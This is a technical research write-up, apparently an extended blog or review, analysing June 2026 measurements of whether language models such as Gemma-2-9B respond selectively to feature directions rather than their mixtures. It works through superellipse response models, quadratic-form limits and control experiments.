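Most of the weights from features to neurons are close to 0, and the rest cluster near 1.5 or −1.5, with the same sign within each neuron. As in the L4 network, each feature has a sparse set of neurons, but each neuron in the set now has a positive or negative sign.

For comparison, Vaintrob and Teixeira trained a network with the same total number of weights but more neurons than features. Its weights settled on five values, apart from small numerical errors. In the network with more features than neurons, the weights scattered apparently at random around the centre of each cluster. The researchers trained on practically unlimited data and treated all features alike, so this scatter doesn't come from a shortage of examples.

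Vaintrob explains it by what physicists call frustration. Three magnets in a triangle cannot all point in opposite directions to one another, so at least two must point the same way, and a large lattice of such triangles has a huge number of equally good arrangements. In the network, there are not enough directions at right angles to one another for all the features. According to a simplified theory, almost any random choice of neurons for each feature is then about equally good. But in a random choice some pairs of features overlap more than others, and the individual weights shift to compensate.

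The same effect might explain why the weights within a codeword vary in the L4 network, though the task and activation function differ. The theory is preliminary. It predicts bell-shaped scatter within each cluster, which roughly fits the central cluster but not the outer ones. With the more common activation function GELU and a softmax loss, the weights formed less regular clouds.

The denoising network shows that training can produce an error-correcting layer in shared dimensions when the task directly rewards error correction. It doesn't show that a network would develop such a layer just because its later computations need clean inputs. It also doesn't establish how selective a trained denoiser is for feature directions, which the June 2026 experiments measure separately.

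The L4 network can't settle this either. It has one layer of computation, and its outputs go straight to the loss. No one has demonstrated an error-correction layer in it, and it would gain little from one because errors can't grow from layer to layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether networks with several layers and narrow connections between them would learn similar codes, and whether those networks would develop anything like the correction layers of 2024.

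## Why a quadratic response cannot favour features, June 2026

Language models have many layers in which errors could grow, but nobody knows their true features. In June 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim proposed a test that needs only candidate feature directions. The experimenter pushes an activation along two candidates and along their mixtures, then summarises the result as an exponent, p. They argue that p must be above 2 if a network favours its features. The threshold of 2 is right, but part of their argument relies on a ranking of directions that no value of p can guarantee.

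### A response model with one exponent

Let v be the push, meaning the arrow that we add to an activation, and let R(v) be the size of the resulting change in a later layer. The model is

R(v) = G(w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + …)

We write G for the paper's outer function F, because F already stands for the number of features. The non-negative weight wᵢ measures how sensitive the network is to feature i. We call the sum inside the brackets the score of the push. G turns this score into a response and can have almost any shape, including the flat start of an activation plateau, as long as a higher score gives a higher response. Two pushes with the same score then have the same effect, and a push leaves the plateau once its score reaches a certain level. Comparisons between directions therefore depend only on the weights and on p.

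Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the weights from pushes along single directions. Suppose a push along f₁ alone leaves the plateau at length a₁, and a push along f₂ alone leaves it at length a₂. If we choose units in which the plateau ends at a score of 1, the weights are 1/a₁^p and 1/a₂^p. For two directions at a right angle, a push with components c₁ and c₂ leaves the plateau when

(|c₁|/a₁)^p + (|c₂|/a₂)^p = 1

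This curve is a superellipse. After we divide each component by its own breaking length, the curve is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. We leave all other features out of the equation, assuming they barely overlap with either direction.

As p goes to infinity, only the largest term matters. If both rescaled components are 0.9, their squares add up to 1.62, but their hundredth powers add up to 0.00005. The features then have independent thresholds, and the push stays on the plateau until one component reaches its own, as in the correction layer that Hänni and colleagues designed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim doubt that thresholds in language models are fully independent, so they expect p to be between 2 and infinity.

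Apart from its sign, the score has the same form as the energy of a dense associative memory, where a power above 2 also favours pure patterns over mixtures. But the response model describes only how strongly later layers react to a push, so it doesn't imply that a language model stores patterns or moves its activations toward them.

### What happens at p = 2

With p = 2, each term of the score is a weight times (fᵢ·v)², which equals vᵀfᵢfᵢᵀv. The whole score becomes

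vᵀAv, where A = w₁f₁f₁ᵀ + w₂f₂f₂ᵀ + …

This is a quadratic form whose matrix A is d by d, however many features contribute to it. A has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the score of a push of length 1 along it. The score of any other push of length 1 is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the push along the eigenvectors. At most d eigenvalues can be nonzero, while superposition requires more than d features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that a quadratic response cannot score that many directions above all others. They add that it fails even without superposition, whether or not the eigenvalues are equal.

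If all eigenvalues are equal, every weighted average of them is the same, so all directions get the same score. In a plane, this is the case for three equally weighted features in a triangle and for two at a right angle. In fact, the response doesn't even determine which directions are the features. Let g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. For every push,

(f₁·v)² + (f₂·v)² = (g₁·v)² + (g₂·v)²

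A network whose features are cat and car would therefore respond exactly like one with an even mixture of cat and car as one feature and their scaled difference as the other. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012) describe this ambiguity for matrices in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* and show that it disappears with third powers. It also disappears with fourth powers, where a push of length 1 along f₁ scores 1 if the features are f₁ and f₂, but 1/2 if they are g₁ and g₂.

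If the eigenvalues are unequal, some mixtures score higher than the weakest features. Suppose features f₁ and f₂ are at a right angle, and a push of length 1 scores 4 along f₁ and 1 along f₂. An equal mixture of the two scores 2.5, and a push tilted only 10 degrees from f₂ toward f₁ scores 1.09. The feature f₂ has the lowest score of any direction in the plane.

The paper supports the limit of d by stating that a quadratic form has only d degrees of freedom. That count is too low, because a symmetric matrix with d rows has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. The limit therefore doesn't come from a shortage of adjustable numbers.

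The shape of a quadratic form sets a much stricter limit, because its only local peaks are the directions with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Anandkumar and colleagues state this result directly for the quadratic score. If a push tilts by an angle θ from an axis with a smaller eigenvalue λ toward the top axis, the score becomes λcos²θ + λ₁sin²θ. This is higher than λ for every tilt up to 90 degrees, however small, so the axis with the smaller eigenvalue can't be a local peak. A direction that lies on no axis of A can't be one either, because the score always rises on one side of it. Ma (2021) uses the same tilt in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* to prove that the search for the best simple approximation of a matrix has no false solutions.

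A quadratic response can therefore have at most one pair of isolated peaks, in opposite directions, in a space of any size. If several axes share the largest eigenvalue, all their mixtures produce the same response as the axes themselves, so no peak is isolated. This is a better reason to reject p = 2 than the one in the paper, because it only requires two features at different angles to each produce a stronger response than nearby directions, while the paper's reason requires every feature to produce a stronger response than every non-feature.

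### How much further a mixture must go

Above p = 2, we can calculate the advantage of a pure direction. Suppose the features are at right angles and have equal weights, and a pure push leaves the plateau at length 1. An even mixture of n features with length L has a component of L/√n along each of them. Its score is n(L/√n)^p, which reaches 1 at

L = n^(1/2 − 1/p)

The paper doesn't give this formula, but it follows from the response model. The table shows how much longer the mixture has to be than a pure push.

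| Exponent p | Mixture of 2 | Mixture of 3 | Mixture of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.3 | 4.6% | 7.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 47% |
| 4 | 19% | 32% | 78% |
| Infinite | 41% | 73% | 216% |

Below 2 the advantage reverses. At p = 1, an even mixture of two features leaves the plateau at a length of only 0.71.

At p = 2.3, which is typical of the language-model measurements, pure directions have only a small advantage over mixtures of two. A mixture needs a push 4.6 percent longer than a pure direction does, about a ninth of the extra length that independent thresholds would require. The extra length rises fastest just above p = 2 and then levels off, reaching half its maximum of 41 percent at about p = 4.4.

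The columns for more than two features need more caution, because the researchers fit p to pairs and the same exponent may not describe larger mixtures. One can check this in their own toy network, a denoising network modelled on Vaintrob's in which 8,192 features share 1,024 neurons. Each feature has its own axis in the input, so the features are exactly at right angles there. Pushes along each of two features left the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, and a push along their even mixture left it at 4.70, about 12 percent further, as the formula predicts for p = 3.

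Random directions left the plateau at 5.93, about 41 percent further than the features. A random direction mixes all 8,192 features in uneven amounts. Summing the response model over all of them with an exponent near 3 predicts that a random push would have to be more than three times as long as a push along one feature. The actual network is much less selective against this kind of mixture, probably because the features share neurons. A push along one feature moves about 100 neurons, while a random push moves all 1,024 by smaller amounts. Across the neurons, a random push is therefore only about ten times as spread out as a push along one feature, not thousands of times. The exponent is a reasonable summary of how two features combine, but we shouldn't use it to predict how well a network suppresses interference from many features at once.

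### When some features are more sensitive than others

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reject p = 2 partly because some non-feature directions draw more response than the weakest features. This also happens at every other exponent unless all features are equally sensitive, because directions close to the strongest feature draw more response than the weaker features. It happens even when features have independent thresholds. Suppose f₁ leaves the plateau at length 1 and f₂, at a right angle to it, at length 2. A push halfway between them reaches the threshold for f₁ at length 1.41, before a push along f₂ would have any effect. Raising p therefore doesn't secure global selectivity, which requires every feature to draw more response than every non-feature direction.

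It does secure selectivity in the local sense, at least for features at right angles. Tilt a push by a small angle δ, in radians, from a weak feature i toward a strong feature j. The score becomes approximately

wᵢ(1 − pδ²/2) + wⱼδ^p

A tilt of δ towards feature j lowers the score in proportion to δ² and raises it in proportion to δ^p. For p above 2, δ^p shrinks faster than δ² as δ approaches zero, so the loss outweighs the gain for all sufficiently small tilts, however large wⱼ is. Each feature is therefore a local peak. At p = 2, the loss and gain shrink at the same rate, so the score rises towards whichever feature has the larger weight.

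Anandkumar and colleagues proved a stronger version for third powers. When the directions are at right angles and the weights are positive, the features are the only isolated local peaks, so no mixture is one. They cube the readings without taking absolute values, so the opposite of a feature isn't a peak, although it is in the response model. Overlapping directions are harder to analyse, but they can still produce peaks. For fourth powers and equal weights, Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, proved that a large number of random directions, well above d but below d², almost always produces one peak near each direction and one near its opposite. They found no other peaks among pushes that score slightly above the average.

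Knowing that a peak exists tells us little about its width. The paper doesn't address width, but we can calculate how far a push can tilt from the weaker of two features toward the stronger one before it produces a larger response than a push along the weaker feature itself. For the columns, we assume that the stronger feature leaves the plateau at a half or a quarter of the push length at which the weaker one does.

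| Exponent p | Stronger feature twice as sensitive | Stronger feature four times as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 2.3 | 0.4° | 0.002° |
| 3 | 11° | 1.3° |
| 4 | 20° | 5° |
| Infinite | 30° | 14° |

At p = 2.3, the response still has a peak at the weaker feature, but the peak is very narrow. A candidate direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the true feature is 8 degrees away from it, far outside the peak. A search for local peaks in the response would therefore miss most of the weak features, even if the response model were exactly right. Large differences in sensitivity are plausible, given the factor of up to about 70 between directions in the paper.

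The normalised sense avoids this problem by removing the weights. Once we divide each component by its own breaking length, the boundary is the same superellipse for every pair with the same p. At p = 3, an even mixture in these rescaled units must be 12 percent longer than either ingredient to reach the boundary, whether the two features are equally sensitive or differ by a factor of 70. The experiments measure this sense, so an exponent above 2 for a pair of features means that the network suppresses their mixture relative to its ingredients, not that features are the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

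### Very small pushes are always quadratic

A low exponent can also result from pushes that are too short. This argument is not in the paper, but it follows from ordinary calculus. If a network is smooth, a very small push v changes a later layer by approximately Jv, where the matrix J contains the first derivatives of that layer with respect to the activation. The squared length of the change is

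|Jv|² = vᵀJᵀJv

This is a quadratic form with A = JᵀJ. The formula applies to any smooth network, including one that corrects errors well, as long as Jv is not zero. The paper's other two measures of response, the cosine distance between activations and the change in predicted probabilities, are also quadratic for very small changes. In a ReLU network, the formula is exact until the push switches a neuron on or off, provided no neuron starts exactly at its threshold.

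Selectivity can therefore appear only once pushes are long enough to leave this linear range. Suppose a later layer reads two features and maps each reading x to 0.1x + x³. A push of length 0.1 along an equal mixture of the two features changes the output 95 percent as much as a push of the same length along one feature. For pushes of length 1, the figure is 55 percent. Someone who measured only the short pushes would see almost no preference for features.

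If the first derivative is exactly zero, as it is for a neuron that computes tanh(x)³ at x = 0, higher powers determine the response to even the smallest pushes. If each feature had its own such neuron, the squared change for small pushes would be the sum of the sixth powers of the readings, which corresponds to p = 6. Real activation plateaus are only nearly flat, so a small linear response usually remains.

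An early prediction about plateaus and a later one about features are compatible because they concern pushes of different lengths. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim reasoned that if a network corrects errors, small variations along a feature direction should not affect its outputs. In 2026, he and Ferreira da Silva expected networks to be more sensitive along feature directions than along others. An error-correcting layer can ignore a feature reading of 0.1 as noise and still respond to a reading of 0.7, which an even mixture of the same length wouldn't reach.

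### A quadratic response that looks selective

Measuring beyond the linear range doesn't remove every difficulty, because a quadratic response can also produce an exponent above 2. The two-feature equation contains no term for an interaction between the directions, but a general quadratic form does. If we push along c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, the squared change is

c₁²|Jf₁|² + c₂²|Jf₂|² + 2c₁c₂(Jf₁·Jf₂)

The last term depends on whether the two pushes change the later layer in similar or opposing ways. If the changes partly oppose each other, the mixture has a weaker effect than its components, even though the network favours neither direction. This can happen even when f₁ and f₂ are exactly perpendicular.

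If the two changes interact even slightly, with a cosine of −0.09, an even mixture in rescaled units has to be about 4.6 percent longer than a pure push, the same as at p = 2.3. Between the two pure directions, the resulting tilted ellipse stays within 1 percent of the p = 2.3 superellipse, so fit quality would hardly distinguish the two.

Reversing one of the two directions would reveal the interaction, since the cosine becomes +0.09 and the fitted exponent drops to about 1.8. A selective response that follows the model would give an exponent above 2 in both cases, because the model treats a direction and its opposite alike. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim vary the mixing angle from 0 to 90 degrees, which covers only one of the two sign combinations for each pair. Interactions could explain an average exponent above 2 over many pairs only if the changes opposed each other more often than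 they reinforced each other. That would be a coincidence for unrelated directions, but the signs are not random when an experimenter builds the directions from contrasting prompts.

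## Measuring selectivity in language models, June 2026

The June 2026 experiment grew out of earlier experiments that changed activations inside language models. Researchers had found that most small changes hardly affect later layers, but changes along some directions have much larger effects.

### Activation plateaus

In 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel fed ten-token pieces of web text to GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 dimensions. At an early layer, they rotated the last token's activation toward a random direction without changing its length, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They changed immediately when the rotation started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance (how strongly activations vary along each direction) as real ones.

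A rotation of 40 degrees changes an activation by about 68 percent of its length, so the flat range is wide. Error correction could explain this. A uniformly random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.036 along any given feature direction. The rotation therefore shifts each feature's reading by only about 2 percent of the activation's length, and a network that removes small readings would remove most of the change. Heimersheim gave a similar explanation but warned that GPT-2 might also behave oddly on activations that never occur in practice.

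Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved an activation in OLMo and Qwen2 models from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. When the prompts were similar, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Models with random weights had no flat ranges, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, so models seem to learn the flat ranges. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but noted Gemma as an exception, without giving details. The June 2026 experiment mainly used Gemma-2-9B.

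Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the part of the network that produces the flat ranges, or plateaus. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which is an ordinary layer of neurons. They froze the output of one type of block in GPT-2 Large at its average value while changing the activation. Freezing the attention blocks made little difference, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. If this is error correction, many layers seem to contribute to it, unlike in the 2024 construction, which has dedicated correction layers.

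Another result is harder to reconcile with error correction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If these directions are the network's features and the network restores clean combinations of features, there should be plateaus around the artificial activations. These plateaus were much weaker than those around real activations, even when the researchers imitated the overlaps between the directions in a real activation. Either the autoencoder's directions are not quite the network's features, or the network restores only certain combinations of features.

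### Directions with large effects

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a push toward another real activation ended the plateau sooner than a push toward a random one. This looked like evidence for features, because the difference between two real activations should involve a limited number of features.

Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Pushing the original activation toward another one also subtracts part of the original, which has a large effect of its own. When they instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated activations, real activations had almost the same effect as artificial ones with the same covariance. Both had more effect than uniformly random directions. SAE directions did too, but some had less effect than the covariance-matched directions. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024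 report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

Researchers can also search for directions with large effects. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced a method for this, now known as MELBO. It adds a vector of fixed length to an early layer and adjusts the vector's direction by gradient ascent to maximize the change in activations at a later layer. The method requires no labels and can work with a single prompt. Different random starting points can lead to different directions.

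For most examples, Mack found an intermediate length at which the vectors changed what the model wrote about but kept its text fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the original answer or left it unchanged. Activation plateaus would explain the difference, since a vector of a given length can leave the plateau in one direction but not in another.

A direction with a large effect isn't necessarily a feature, however. The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) starts from one MELBO vector and constructs many others at right angles to it that lead to similar behaviour. At most a few of them can be the direction for writing code, if there is such a direction. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) compares MELBO with a method that takes less compute and needs only the first derivatives between two layers.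 The two methods shifted the model's preference between answers by similar amounts. First derivatives describe the range in which the response is quadratic, so a method can find influential directions even where the response doesn't favour features over their mixtures.

### How the experiment obtains p

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared directions with their mixtures. They took 30 five-token pieces of web text and recorded the activation of the last token at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. They call these 30 starting points anchors. Each anchor a was rotated by an angle α toward a chosen direction:

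new activation = cos(α) × a + sin(α) × |a| × u

Here |a| is the length of a, and u is the chosen direction after they removed its component along a and rescaled it to length 1. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They took the median over the 30 anchors at each angle to get one response curve per direction.

For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the lower of the two curves' maxima, so both curves reach it. A curve's plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which it exceeds the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a common threshold for all directions, but the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive ones crossed it almost immediately.

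The name "plateau-breaking angle" is slightly misleading, because the threshold lies well above the flat part of the curve. The method would give an angle even for a curve without a plateau, so the earlier remark about Gemma does not rule out the measurement. However, p describes the shape of the response at half height, not at the edge of the plateau.

To test mixtures, the researchers made the two directions perpendicular and combined them in varying proportions, from only the first to only the second. They measured the plateau-breaking angle for each mixture and split the push at that angle into its components along the two directions. They divided each component by the push required to break the plateau along that direction alone, then chose the p whose superellipse came closest to the points. A typical fit used 33 points.

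One pair consisted of a direction for wealth and one for gender. The fit gave p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2 percent away from the fitted curve. The researchers also tested how rotations toward these directions changed the model's continuation of "The other day I met someone who". After a rotation of 30 degrees toward poverty, the model wrote about a man with no money for food. After 20 degrees toward the feminine end of the gender direction, it wrote about a woman's earrings. After 30 degrees toward a combination of the two, it wrote about a homeless woman. The later layers can therefore read both properties from a mixture if the rotation is large enough.

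### Candidate features and controls

Three of the six types of direction were candidates for features. The main type was **contrastive directions**, which come from matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. Averaging the difference in activations over at least 30 such pairs should cancel most of what is specific to a single sentence. Of the 33 contrastive directions, 14 were for concepts such as age, honesty and verb tense, ten were for natural languages and nine were for programming languages. The second type was the 33 most active directions of a published SAE for Gemma-2-9B, and the third was MELBO directions.

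The other three types served as controls. Uniformly random directions are the simplest, but unlike contrastive directions, they represent no concept and don't reflect how real activations vary. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which real activations vary most, but these need not be features either.

**Random-difference directions** are the strictest control. Like contrastive directions, each is the average of 30 differences between activations, but the prompts are paired at random. They have the covariance of real activations, which confounded the 2024 comparisons, but the pairs share no concept. If contrastive directions had a high p only because they are differences between real activations, random-difference directions should have a high p too.

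An English sentence and a piece of code usually end in different tokens, and an activation at layer 2 probably still depends strongly on the token itself. Some contrastive directions may therefore partly represent the difference between, say, a full stop and a closing bracket. Such a direction could still be a feature, but not the one its label suggests.

### The measured exponents

The last column converts the median p into the extra length that an even mixture of two directions needs, compared with a pure direction.

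| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean | Median p | Extra length for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

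The contrastive figures come from 318 pairs that share only 33 directions. The pairs are therefore not independent, so the researchers calculated the intervals by resampling directions instead of pairs. The interval for contrastive directions still lies well above those of all three controls. This is the experiment's strongest result because the comparison with random-difference directions rules out the simplest alternative explanation.

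The SAE result is also clearly separated from the controls, but it comes from only one model. The MELBO result is weaker because its interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps with those of all the controls. MELBO also selects directions at which the response peaks, which partly explains the weaker response to nearby mixtures. The selection does not fully explain it, because the same search in a network with a purely quadratic response would still find directions with p = 2.

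### Other models and settings

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the contrastive measurement in five more models, one each from the Yi, Aya, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, they varied the layer at which they changed the activation (5, 10 or 20 instead of 2), the layer at which they measured the response, the token position and the source of the anchors, which included Chinese Wikipedia and code. They also tried two other measures of response in place of the distance between activations. In all these settings, the mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50.

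Two of the variations address weaknesses of the basic method. Rotation shrinks the original activation as it adds the new direction, and this shrinking could affect the later layers, especially at large angles. When the researchers added the push and left the original activation intact, p remained above 2. The result also held when they halved and doubled the threshold, to a quarter and all of the lower maximum, so it does not depend on measuring at half height. However, even the lowest threshold was not at the edge of the plateau.

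The detailed results for these settings cover only contrastive directions, so they don't show whether the controls also stay near 2 in the other five models. None of the variations reverses one direction of a pair, so the two pushes may still partly cancel in later layers and raise p without any selectivity. The random-difference control doesn't rule this out, because the signs of its directions are random.

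In a further test, the researchers took 40 contrastive pairs and rotated each direction step by step toward its own random direction. They repeated this with four sets of random directions. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0, which shows that the effect is specific to the contrastive directions and fades with distance from them. The test does not show that these directions are the best available. A random rotation in thousands of dimensions almost never leads toward a particular feature, so p would also fall if the starting direction only roughly approximated a feature.

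### A check with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a network whose true features they knew, a version of Vaintrob's denoising network with 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. They set each weight at random to −1, 0 or 1 instead of training it, and adjusted only how sparse the weights were and how strongly the network scaled its inputs and outputs. With two features active, they pushed the input along pairs of inactive features and their mixtures.

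The fitted p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the pushes toward random directions. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true feature (an angle of 37 degrees), p was between 2.3 and 2.6. They conclude that a p of about 2.3 in language models is compatible with a much higher value for the true features, and that their measurements are probably lower bounds.

A p of 2.3 may be a lower bound, but nobody knows how far contrastive directions are from a language model's true features. The same value could come from a highly selective network with poorly aligned directions or a barely selective network with well-aligned ones. Calling it a lower bound also assumes that misalignment is the main source of error, but cancellation between the two pushes could raise p.

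The denoising network is also an easier case than a language model, because the researchers pushed its input, where the features are still at right angles. In a language model, they changed an activation that already holds the features in superposition.

The network's activation function, tanh(x)³, may account for most of the high p. Suppose each feature had its own neuron with this function. With the threshold again at half the maximum response, a push along one feature reaches the threshold when the neuron's input is 1.08. A push along an even mixture of two features must be 15 percent longer to reach the threshold, which corresponds to a p of about 3.4. With tanh(x), which is not flat around zero, p is only about 1.75, even though the features are just as separate. The fitted exponent therefore depends on the shape of each neuron's response as well as on how features are represented.

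The highest p occurred with 16 times as many features as neurons, but this comparison is also confounded, because the researchers chose the sparsity of the weights separately for each size. Each feature connected to about 15 percent of the neurons in the smallest network and 7.5 percent in the largest, so two features in the largest network shared a smaller fraction of their neurons. That alone could bring p closer to the value for separate neurons.

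The check shows that the procedure gives a p above 2 for true features in a network designed to remove noise, and a lower p when the directions are misaligned. The researchers put little weight on the exact values because the network has only two layers and its features are either present or absent. They suggest extending the test to deeper networks and standard activation functions.

### Robustness or a curved surface

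A network could have plateaus without correcting interference between features. Training may favour networks whose predictions don't change with small disturbances, perhaps because activations lie in broad basins of attraction, regions that later layers map to similar outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept this possibility but reply that it does not affect their main result, which is that contrastive directions have a p above 2 and the controls do not.

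That reply supports the claim that the network treats some directions preferentially, but not the claim that it computes in superposition. A network can be selective even when its features share no dimensions, as the calculation with separate neurons shows. Feature-specific error correction is expected to produce a p above 2, but so are other mechanisms. A p of 2 would not have ruled out computation in superposition either, because the 2024 theory does not prove that every network computing in superposition needs error correction.

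Another possible explanation is that real activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. Later layers might return an activation to this surface after a small push, without treating any fixed direction specially. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite earlier work in which neural networks were least sensitive near their training data. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim agree that this explanation would broadly fit their observations.

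It could explain the weaker response to mixtures. A change from English to French stays near the surface, because the model sees both kinds of text. A change halfway toward both French and Lisp code might leave the surface, and later layers might then remove part of the change. If so, p should be higher for concepts that rarely occur together than for concepts that often do. Wealth and gender occur together in many texts, yet their p of 2.40 is slightly above the median for contrastive pairs. One pair is too little evidence, but sorting the same measurements by how often the two concepts occur together could test the explanation.

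Work by Giglemiani and colleagues gives some support to the idea of a surface. They pushed real activations toward various targets and recorded the length of the push at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. This length averaged 20.6 for real targets, 26.2 for random ones, and 24.8 for combinations of SAE directions that matched only how often the directions occur. It fell to 21.7 when the combinations also imitated the overlaps between directions in real activations, partly because these combinations were closer to the starting point. Still, real activations seem to have a structure that an arbitrary list of active features lacks.

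### Searching for a high exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have not published the details of their preliminary search, but its result supports their view that a direction with p above 2 is not necessarily a feature. The result resembles the problem with MELBO, where many perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour. A large network has many nonlinear steps, and a search over every direction may find places where two pushes happen to combine weakly. The contrastive directions are better evidence because the researchers chose them by their meaning before measuring p.

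It is harder to establish whether a p above 2 is necessary, because nobody has a list of true features to check. A candidate could score close to 2 because it is not a feature, because it overlaps weakly with many other features, or because the network does not suppress mixtures involving it. The denoising network would allow a cleaner test, because its features are known and researchers could check whether a search for the highest p recovers them.

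### A small effect in perpendicular pairs

The measured preference for pure directions is small. If two directions each reach the threshold at a rotation of 30 degrees, their even mixture needs 31.5 degrees at the contrastive median of 2.3. It would need 45 degrees if the two had fully independent thresholds.

The difference is also not much larger than the error in the fits. The boundary for p = 2.3 lies about 2.5 percent outside the one for p = 2, averaged over all mixing proportions, while the median distance between the measured points and the fitted curve was below 2 percent in every setting. A single pair therefore gives only limited evidence, and the case for selectivity rests on the averages over many pairs and on the contrast with the controls. An effect this small would remove little interference by itself. Slight suppression in many layers could add up to a larger effect, but the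 measurement already includes nearly all the layers after layer 2.

The experiment also leaves out the pairs in which features interfere most directly. Of the 528 possible contrastive pairs, the researchers dropped the 210 whose directions had a cosine outside the range −0.1 to 0.1, including some that combine two natural languages. They had good reason to drop them, because making two directions perpendicular requires removing from one everything it shares with the other. At a cosine of 0.1, the altered direction still has a cosine of 0.995 with the original, but at 0.5 this falls to 0.87, and the test would no longer measure the labelled concept.

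As a result, we know how the models respond to mixtures of nearly perpendicular directions, such as those for wealth and gender, but not whether they can distinguish languages whose directions overlap. If the directions for Spanish and Portuguese overlap strongly, a push toward Spanish also raises the reading for Portuguese. A selective network would have to ignore that increase while still responding to Portuguese when it is present. Testing this would require a model of the response that allows for overlap instead of removing it beforehand.

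The interference in a network normally combines small contributions from many active features, unlike a mixture of two directions. Random directions come closer to this because they overlap slightly with many features. In the wealth and gender example, a push along either direction had more effect than a random push for at least 63 percent of the anchors at every angle. But uniformly random directions are a weak control. The value of p does not measure this difference in effect, because the fit divides out each direction's own sensitivity. How well a network can suppress interference from many features depends on how its feature directions overlap across the whole code.

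## Which arrangements of directions permit selectivity

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made the two directions in each pair perpendicular and assumed that all other features contribute almost nothing to the response. In superposition, however, a push along one feature also changes the readings of many others. We can add these readings back to the response model and give every feature the same weight, so that a push v scores

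|f₁·v|^p + |f₂·v|^p + |f₃·v|^p + …

with one term for every feature. The June 2026 paper does not take this step. The figures below for the triangle, the icosahedron and random codes are new calculations from its model, not published results.

### Three directions in a plane

When three features lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, a push of length 1 along f₁ gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Its score, the sum of the readings' absolute values each raised to the power p, is 1 + 2 × 0.5^p. The mixture (f₁ − f₃)/√3 also has length 1 and lies 30 degrees from f₁. Its readings are 0.87, 0 and −0.87, so its score is 2 × 0.87^p.

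| Exponent p | Feature f₁ | Mixture 30 degrees away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.84 |

At p = 3, the mixture scores higher than the features. At p = 4, every direction in the plane has the same score, and the features score higher than the mixture only when p is above 4. When p is between 2 and 4, each feature is at a local minimum, so tilting the push slightly to either side raises the score.

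In the triangle, the readings of f₂ and f₃ start at a size of 0.5. A small tilt makes one larger and the other smaller, and for p between 2 and 4 the net gain exceeds what f₁ loses. This could not happen with features at right angles, because the readings of the other features start at zero.

The effect is small. At p = 2.3, the mixture needs a push only about 1 percent shorter than the feature does. But it shows that an exponent above 2 doesn't guarantee that features are peaks when their directions overlap.

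### Why very even codes cancel the preference

The same thing happens in three dimensions. The lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron give six feature directions, any two of which have an overlap of 0.447 or −0.447. At p = 3, a feature scores 1.45, while the direction through the centre of a face, an even mixture of the three features at its corners, scores 1.53. At p = 4, every direction in space scores exactly 1.2. At p = 6, a feature scores 1.04 and the mixture scores 0.76.

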